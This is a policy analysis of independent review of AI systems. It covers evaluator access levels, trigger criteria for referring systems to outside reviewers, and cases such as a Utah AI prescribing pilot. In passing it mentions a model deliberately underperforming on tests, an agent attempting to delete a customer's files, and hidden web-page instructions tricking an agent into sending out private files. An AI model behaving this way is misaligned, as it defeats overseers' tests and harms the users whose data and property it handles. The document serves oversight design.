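An outside reviewer's right to publish its conclusions is less useful if it has to keep the evidence secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

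In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled standards, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish evidence about risk so that researchers can develop such standards in the open.

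This argument is stronger because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A trusted expert's summary would have been almost as useful as the evidence itself if the evidence had been clear, but when evidence is ambiguous, readers need to know how other competent people would interpret it.

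But Anthropic has a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, since details that help competitors build powerful models faster could increase the risk. A company could reduce this conflict by showing the same confidential evidence to two evaluators that do not work together and letting both publish their conclusions. If the two disagreed, the public would learn how uncertain the evidence was without seeing any of it.

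### Why access and time matter

Outside testers can only find problems that their access lets them look for. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make the term more definite:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might be enough |
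|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive information, for example about training and safeguards | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

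METR's test of Mythos 5 was close to the lowest level. The model solved tasks that earlier public models had failed, so there was a good case for the middle level.

Testers with only black-box access may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it has just failed to show it. They can assess the model more accurately if the developer lets them read its written reasoning or gives them a version that does not refuse harmful requests. If they have to wait for the public release, the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can leave them with too few results for reliable statistics.

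Short deadlines also restrict testers. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days. Testers in a hurry have to reuse old tests, but with a few more weeks they can design new ones for that model, correct mistakes and run the tests again.

A favourable result is stronger evidence of safety when the test is deep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that testers never report one that is not there. If a shallow test that would detect the ability 30 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance that the model has it falls only to about 7 percent. The chance falls to about 1 percent if the test would detect the ability 90 percent of the time and still finds nothing. In either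 case, the developer could truthfully announce that outsiders had tested the model and found no danger.

Poor access also makes a referral less worthwhile, because it makes reviewers less likely to stop a harmful deployment. A rule that requires companies to hold reviews but lets them decide how much access reviewers get can therefore produce many reviews that are hardly worth doing.

### The developers' objections

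Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and a version without refusals could help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and escorts. OpenAI used some of these methods in its monitoring review, where researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the premises. This shows that a cautious company can grant deep access, but the claim that such measures are generally sufficient is an untested judgement. Escorts can't stop reviewers from remembering useful ideas they see, and some of the technical tools that would let outsiders analyse a model without seeing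 its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

Speed is a more serious problem if each model has to wait for its own review. A long evaluation can disrupt a release schedule and takes up staff time. One solution is to separate the review from the release. METR (2026), in its June progress report, considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of single models at release. It had tried this earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally over one month. Such assessments do not delay releases, and they cover internal use, which a review at release can miss. However, because they follow a fixed schedule, they can leave a new model unexamined for months.

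Developers can also accept delay when they think the reason is good enough. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. Delaying an unusually capable model by a few weeks for outside testing would be a much smaller change than slowing the training of every model.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic's policy describes external review as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Shared standards and a dedicated contact at each company would save some of the time reviewers now spend negotiating access and waiting for answers. Reviewers gain experience by doing reviews, so a company that waits for the profession to mature before inviting anyone in helps keep it small. For the next few years, however,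 developers and lawmakers will have to choose between shallow reviews of many models and deep reviews of a few.

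## Which trigger criteria the evidence supports for AI

Two proposals from 2026 bear on which AI systems to choose if reviewers can examine only a few in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January, is about the companies that build the most capable models. The November proposal by Kalkar and colleagues also covers ordinary organisations that use AI.

### The published proposals

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent evaluation by considering

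- how severe the potential harm is and whether anyone can reverse it,
- whether the system uses sensitive data,
- how autonomously it acts,
- how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are,
- whether those people can contest its decisions, and
- whether existing oversight can already assess the system independently.

The list has no weights or cut-offs, so two officials could apply it to the same system and disagree.

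A survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) supports part of Kalkar and colleagues' list. It was prepared for a Virginia legislative commission, which the General Assembly had told to study IVOs and what a system of them would cost. According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. Respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. This evidence is fairly weak because the survey collected opinions about reviews, not their results. The survey also came from a university centre where two of Kalkar's group run a project, so it does not independently confirm their list.

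A trigger can determine how thorough a review should be as well as whether to hold one. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on thresholds for triggering audits, but its main proposal is a set of four assurance levels that differ in how thorough the audit is. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper cites METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first examples. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

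The two proposals disagree about what to review. Kalkar and colleagues would attach each finding to a particular service or decision process, never to a developer or a family of models. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that a model can be good at one task and poor at a neighbouring one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditing the whole company, because auditors who approve its best-known product may miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Each side is right about different risks. An audit of the developer will not show how one employer's hiring tool treats older applicants, but it can reveal that the developer's model weights are easy to steal, which a test of the tool would miss.

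They also differ on everyday harm. Kalkar and colleagues object that recent laws and bills concentrate on catastrophes and neglect harms that are already common. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers more than those laws do, including emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm. The paper compared its risk categories with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered everything except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book. A biased hiring tool that ran on an old model would still be outside the paper's scope. Both groups include people whose organisations evaluate AI, so each has some interest in the type of review it recommends.

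Neither list is complete. In the referral inequality, most of the criteria from Kalkar and colleagues help estimate the size of the harm, and the criterion on existing oversight helps estimate what a review would add. But they are little help in estimating how likely a particular system is to be unacceptable. An official who used only these criteria might refer every AI system in a hospital, including those with years of good results. Regulators in other fields judge that likelihood from signs such as novelty, disagreement among staff and recent incidents.

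### The criteria one by one

#### Severe or irreversible harm

An official can estimate the worst plausible harm to one person, the number of people exposed, and the time it would take to notice the harm and undo it. The estimate should also account for how easily people can contest a decision, because a quick appeal makes a wrong decision easier to reverse. Lawmakers should define categories in advance and let a regulator place each system in one.

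Developers supply most of the facts, and they may exaggerate how easily they could withdraw a system. The regulator can check this by requiring a drill in which the developer switches the system off, restores the previous version and records how long this takes.

The clearest support for using severity as a trigger comes from medicine. In the tuberculosis study, doctors' choices implied a testing threshold about 100 times lower for unstable patients than for stable ones. The reasoning applies equally to AI, but the study's numbers cannot be reused, because hospitals have long experience of tuberculosis and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. Severity is therefore best used to decide which systems are eligible for review and how deep the review should go.

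#### Novelty

The EU's device screeners look for novelty, and so did the NIH gene-transfer committee. The NIH's test was easier to apply because it included yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had tried a delivery method in humans. For AI, a screener could check whether outsiders have already reviewed a system with the same abilities in the same type of use, and a public register of past reviews would make that check quick.

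A developer that wants to avoid review will describe its new model as a small improvement on the last one. Ten releases that each score 5 percent higher than the one before compound to a 63 percent improvement. The screener should therefore compare a model with the last one that outsiders reviewed.

The EU screeners request an opinion on only about a tenth of applications, so experts can apply a trigger that includes novelty selectively. EMA's totals do not show whether they chose the right applications. The novelty criterion also suits AI less well, because nearly every frontier release is new in some way. For AI, it should therefore cover only new dangerous abilities and new types of use.

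#### Internal disagreement

The FDA's 2008 draft guidance listed serious scientific disagreement among staff as a reason to consult a committee. An AI developer could ask its safety staff to write down separate risk estimates before they discuss a release. If only some of the estimates were acceptable, the developer would refer the case to external reviewers. Product managers should not run this process, because they could choose agreeable staff or settle arguments in unrecorded conversations. Letting any two members of the safety team refer a case confidentially would make it harder to suppress dissent.

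The evidence for AI trigger criteria is thin. Research on the FDA's committees found that the agency departed from their advice more often when members were divided. This is consistent with second opinions mattering most in contested cases, but it is only indirect evidence.

Agreement among staff should never be a reason to skip a review. People at one company often share assumptions, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers already come from overlapping social circles and think alike about risk.

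#### A thin safety margin

Outside advice is most useful when a small change in the evidence would change the decision. The FDA's 1979 list therefore gives priority to drugs whose benefits and risks are closely balanced. For AI, a simple rule would be to refer a system whenever the range of plausible test results includes the threshold. Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up, just below its threshold of two, would easily have triggered a referral.

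The same rule works for hiring software. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 66 of 200 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.83, above the usual warning level of 0.8. But with so few applicants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.07, so the true ratio might be well below the warning level, or the tool might slightly favour women.

This rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a small test produces a wide range that is more likely to include the limit. They could still understate the uncertainty or train a model to do badly on the test, so an outside evaluator should choose the test and calculate the range. The reasoning from medicine applies well to AI, but it requires a limit, and experts have not agreed on one for many AI risks.

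#### A material change since the last review

Some changes are easy to list in advance, such as new training, a new tool, a weaker filter, a different group of users or less human checking. Deciding which of them matter is harder, and the EU's notified bodies have a financial reason to treat changes to a device as minor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a better method, in which each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. For example, a reviewer might write that a finding applies only while the agent cannot send messages outside the company. The reviewer then defines what counts as a material change, and the developer only has to report facts.

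A developer could split one large change into several small ones, as agencies can split a regulation to stay below the threshold for White House review. Counting all changes since the last review prevents this. Other fields have little evidence on how well change triggers work. AI systems also change far more often than drugs or medical devices, so most changes would need a quick screen before anyone considered a full review.

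#### An incident

The FCA orders reviews when it has concerns about a firm, and the EU's device screeners look for increases in serious incidents. An AI regulator could use reports from users, employees and other companies in the same way. It should count near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a customer's files but lacked permission.

A regulator that relied on incidents alone would review the companies that looked hardest for problems, because a company that monitors badly will have few incidents to report. Anthropic took months to notice the gap in its biological weapons filters, and job applicants in New York could hardly complain about software they did not know about.

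Research on OSHA's inspections supports using incident records to trigger review when harms are frequent. It is much less relevant to rare catastrophes, because the first incident may be the one that review should have prevented.

#### Random selection

Of the seven criteria, random checks have the best experimental evidence, which comes from workplace inspections in California and pollution audits in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiments also suggest that such checks need to be backed by penalties.

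The regulator or another outsider should draw the sample from a complete register. A company could most easily avoid selection by not registering, so inspectors also need to look for unregistered systems.

This evidence applies well to hiring tools and other systems that thousands of organisations use, but poorly to frontier models. If five developers each released a model every two months, a 5 percent sample would contain one or two releases a year, too few to learn much from. A regulator could instead sample from each developer's updates and internal uses, which are far more numerous.

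### Combining the criteria

One option is to add up points for each criterion, as Canada's questionnaire does. But a system that could kill many people might then avoid review because it scored well on everything else. The evidence fits a sequence of decisions better:

1. Severity determines whether a system is eligible and how deep any review should be.
2. An eligible system goes to outsiders if it is novel, has a thin safety margin or has changed materially, unless existing oversight can already answer the question.
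3. A serious incident or serious disagreement among staff leads to a referral even if the system seemed harmless at first.
4. A random sample of the remaining systems also gets a review.

Nobody has tested this combination. Of its parts, random checks and stricter treatment of irreversible harm have the strongest support.

### The rules around the trigger

Whoever decides on a referral should not gain from the deployment. The EU's device screeners come closest to this. An AI screening office would have to be faster than their 21 days, perhaps taking five working days. It would work from a standard form, with penalties for false answers. Companies should submit the form for every eligible system, because a company that may exempt itself first can avoid the screener. Employees and independent scientists also need a way to refer cases the screener has missed.

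If the screener decides against a review, the published reason should name the criterion that seemed to apply and give a fact that shows why a review is unnecessary. "Outsiders reviewed this model with the same tools in March" is a useful reason because anyone can check it, unlike the FDA's stock sentence about an absence of significant issues. The screener should publish the reason before deployment, while there is still time to object.

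The time limit for a review should start when the reviewers confirm that they have the evidence they need. Otherwise a developer could send its documents late and wait for the deadline to pass. If the reviewers run out of time, a reversible deployment could go ahead with a public notice that the review is unfinished, while an irreversible one waits during a short extension.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how a company should answer a review. For each serious problem, the reviewer says what evidence would show that the company has fixed it. The company then either fixes the problem or gives reasons for disputing the finding. The reviewer retests the system and checks that the fix has not caused new problems. A separate panel considers technical disputes, and unresolved problems stay on the record. This process is stricter than the EPA's and Meta's duties to explain themselves, and it would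 have let outsiders check OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring system.

Finally, besides the yearly numbers of eligible and referred cases, the regulator should publish how many cases it referred under each criterion, how long the reviews took and how many deployments changed. Officials who adjusted the trigger now would mostly be guessing. With these figures, they could see whether, for example, reviews of novel systems led to changes more often than reviews after staff disagreements, and adjust the trigger accordingly.

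### Four cases

| | Hiring screener | AI that prescribes acne treatment | Frontier model release | New tools for an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Serious for rejected applicants, who can rarely appeal | Low, since patients can stop the treatment | Possibly catastrophic, and permanent if the weights are public | Depends on what the tools can change |
| Novelty | Low for an established product | High | High if the model has new dangerous abilities | High for an untried combination |
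| Typical material change | A new model or scoring rule | Less checking by physicians | More training or weaker safeguards | The tools themselves |
| Existing oversight | Weak | Strong at first, then weaker | Growing, but mostly voluntary | Often only the developer's tests |
| Suggested response | Review the product, then sample employers | Short outside check before each reduction in oversight | Deep review of major advances, regular review of the company | Review each type of permission |

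#### A hiring screener

A hiring screener clearly meets Kalkar and colleagues' criteria on scale and contestability. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, it would probably not get a review unless it ran on a frontier model. The criteria based on use are more convincing here, because the harm depends on how employers use the scores, and even simple software can cause it. To avoid the loophole in New York's Local Law 144, the trigger should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants.

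It is harder to decide whether one review can serve many employers. Kalkar and colleagues would not let a finding carry over automatically to a different customer base. This is reasonable, because a tool that treats nurses fairly may be unfair to warehouse workers. But if 2,000 employers bought the same tool, this principle could require 2,000 reviews. It would be more practical to review the product once in depth, then run short checks at a random 5 percent of those employers.

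#### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot was one of three new medical AI pilots in the state, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The other two concern prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

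The criteria conflict here. The likely harm is small, which is a reason to use reviewers elsewhere. But the use is new, and each stage removes some of the human checking that made the previous one safe. An early record without serious errors is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of the first 100 patients receives a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is 0.6 percent.

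The physicians' checks count as external review only if the physicians work for neither Nolla nor the state. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's own physicians checked the company's AI, which renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The sample was small, and reviewers who know the AI's answer may accept it too readily. The state has started an independent review.

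Mistakes could be worse in that earlier pilot, which covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Accounts of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live checks for the first 250 patients and later checks for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes live checks for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then checks of a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting by drug class is safer, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are weak evidence that the AI will renew antidepressants correctly.

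The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's 12-month contract with Utah, already contains a trigger for material changes. Any change to the company's plan needs written approval from everyone who signed, so state officials must agree before Nolla adds, say, antibiotic tablets. The contract also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors that the state has vetted. Utah could use this provision to have an independent dermatologist judge a sample of cases, without seeing the AI's choices, before the 101st and 501st patients. This would cost little and would test the most important decision, whether to reduce the checks.

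#### A frontier model release

A new frontier model can meet almost every criterion at once. It may have dangerous abilities that no outsider has examined, and its developer may be unsure whether it has crossed a safety threshold. The severity of the possible harm and the novelty of the model are then both reasons for a deep review.

The criteria conflict when a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model. The new version could in principle still help someone do catastrophic harm, but outsiders may already have reviewed a stronger model with the same safeguards. A short test could confirm that the new version is weaker and that its safeguards work equally well.

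Limiting deep reviews to major advances would save a lot of work. Suppose each review takes six people two months, and ten of the 30 releases in a year are major advances. Reviewing only those ten would require ten full-time reviewers instead of 30.

A review triggered by release can also miss a dangerous model that stays inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that internal tools can have more permissions than the public product. Developers should therefore notify the screener when their staff start using a more capable model widely, and outsiders should review the whole company at regular intervals.

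#### New tools for an existing agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read and summarise invoices. An update then lets the agent make payments and send emails, so a mistake that used to produce a bad summary could now send money to a fraudster. A trigger based on training compute would miss this change because the model is the same.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that a modest change, such as enabling a new tool, can greatly alter the risk. It also warns that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. An agent that can read private files may be harmless until it can also open websites and send messages. Someone could then hide instructions on a web page that trick the agent into sending the files out.

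Reviewing every new tool would be impractical, because customers can connect tools themselves, sometimes several in a day. Most tools also do little harm. A calculator needs no review, even if adding one might meet the material-change criterion. The screener could ask whether the tool can change anything outside the system, whether someone could undo the change, and which other tools the agent already has. Reviewers could then assess types of permission, such as payments of up to $500 with a daily limit, and customers could add any tool within those limits. An agent that needed to exceed them would return to the screener.

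### Objections and replies

For valuable systems, delay can be a decisive objection to review before release. If a harmless product would bring $1 million a day in benefits, a 30-day delay costs $30 million, plus the reviewers' fees. This is a good reason to review systems while people are using them if any harm could be reversed, and to hold back only those whose harm would be permanent.

Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost, because a fee that a large company would barely notice could end their project. But exempting them by size would be a mistake when a small firm's system can do as much harm as a large one's. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund with fees on a sliding scale. An administrator would choose the reviewers and pay them from the fund, which would also stop companies from choosing a lenient reviewer, although larger companies would have to pay more.

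Sharing reviews also lowers the cost per employer. Suppose the deep review of the hiring tool cost $200,000 and each short check cost $20,000. One deep review and checks at 100 of the 2,000 employers would cost $2.2 million, or an average of $1,100 across all 2,000. Separate deep reviews would cost $200,000 per employer.

Reviews can also become a formality. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a profitable evaluation industry will reduce its work to standard checklists, and New York's annual bias audits show how a narrow calculation can satisfy a law. Reviewers should be free to choose their own tests and to say when no reliable method exists. An oversight body could recheck some of their reviews, including random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. These measures would make careless reviews riskier for the reviewer, but they would not provide reliable tests where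 none exist yet.

The shortage of reviewers will last longest. People outside the small community that tests frontier models could help, because a statistician and an employment specialist could review a hiring tool without knowing how to detect deception by a model. Kalkar and colleagues also want part of the fund to pay for training and new evaluation organisations. Some systems that meet the criteria will still have to go without a review for several years. The regulator should publish a list of these systems so that customers and insurers do not mistake a missing review for a favourable one.
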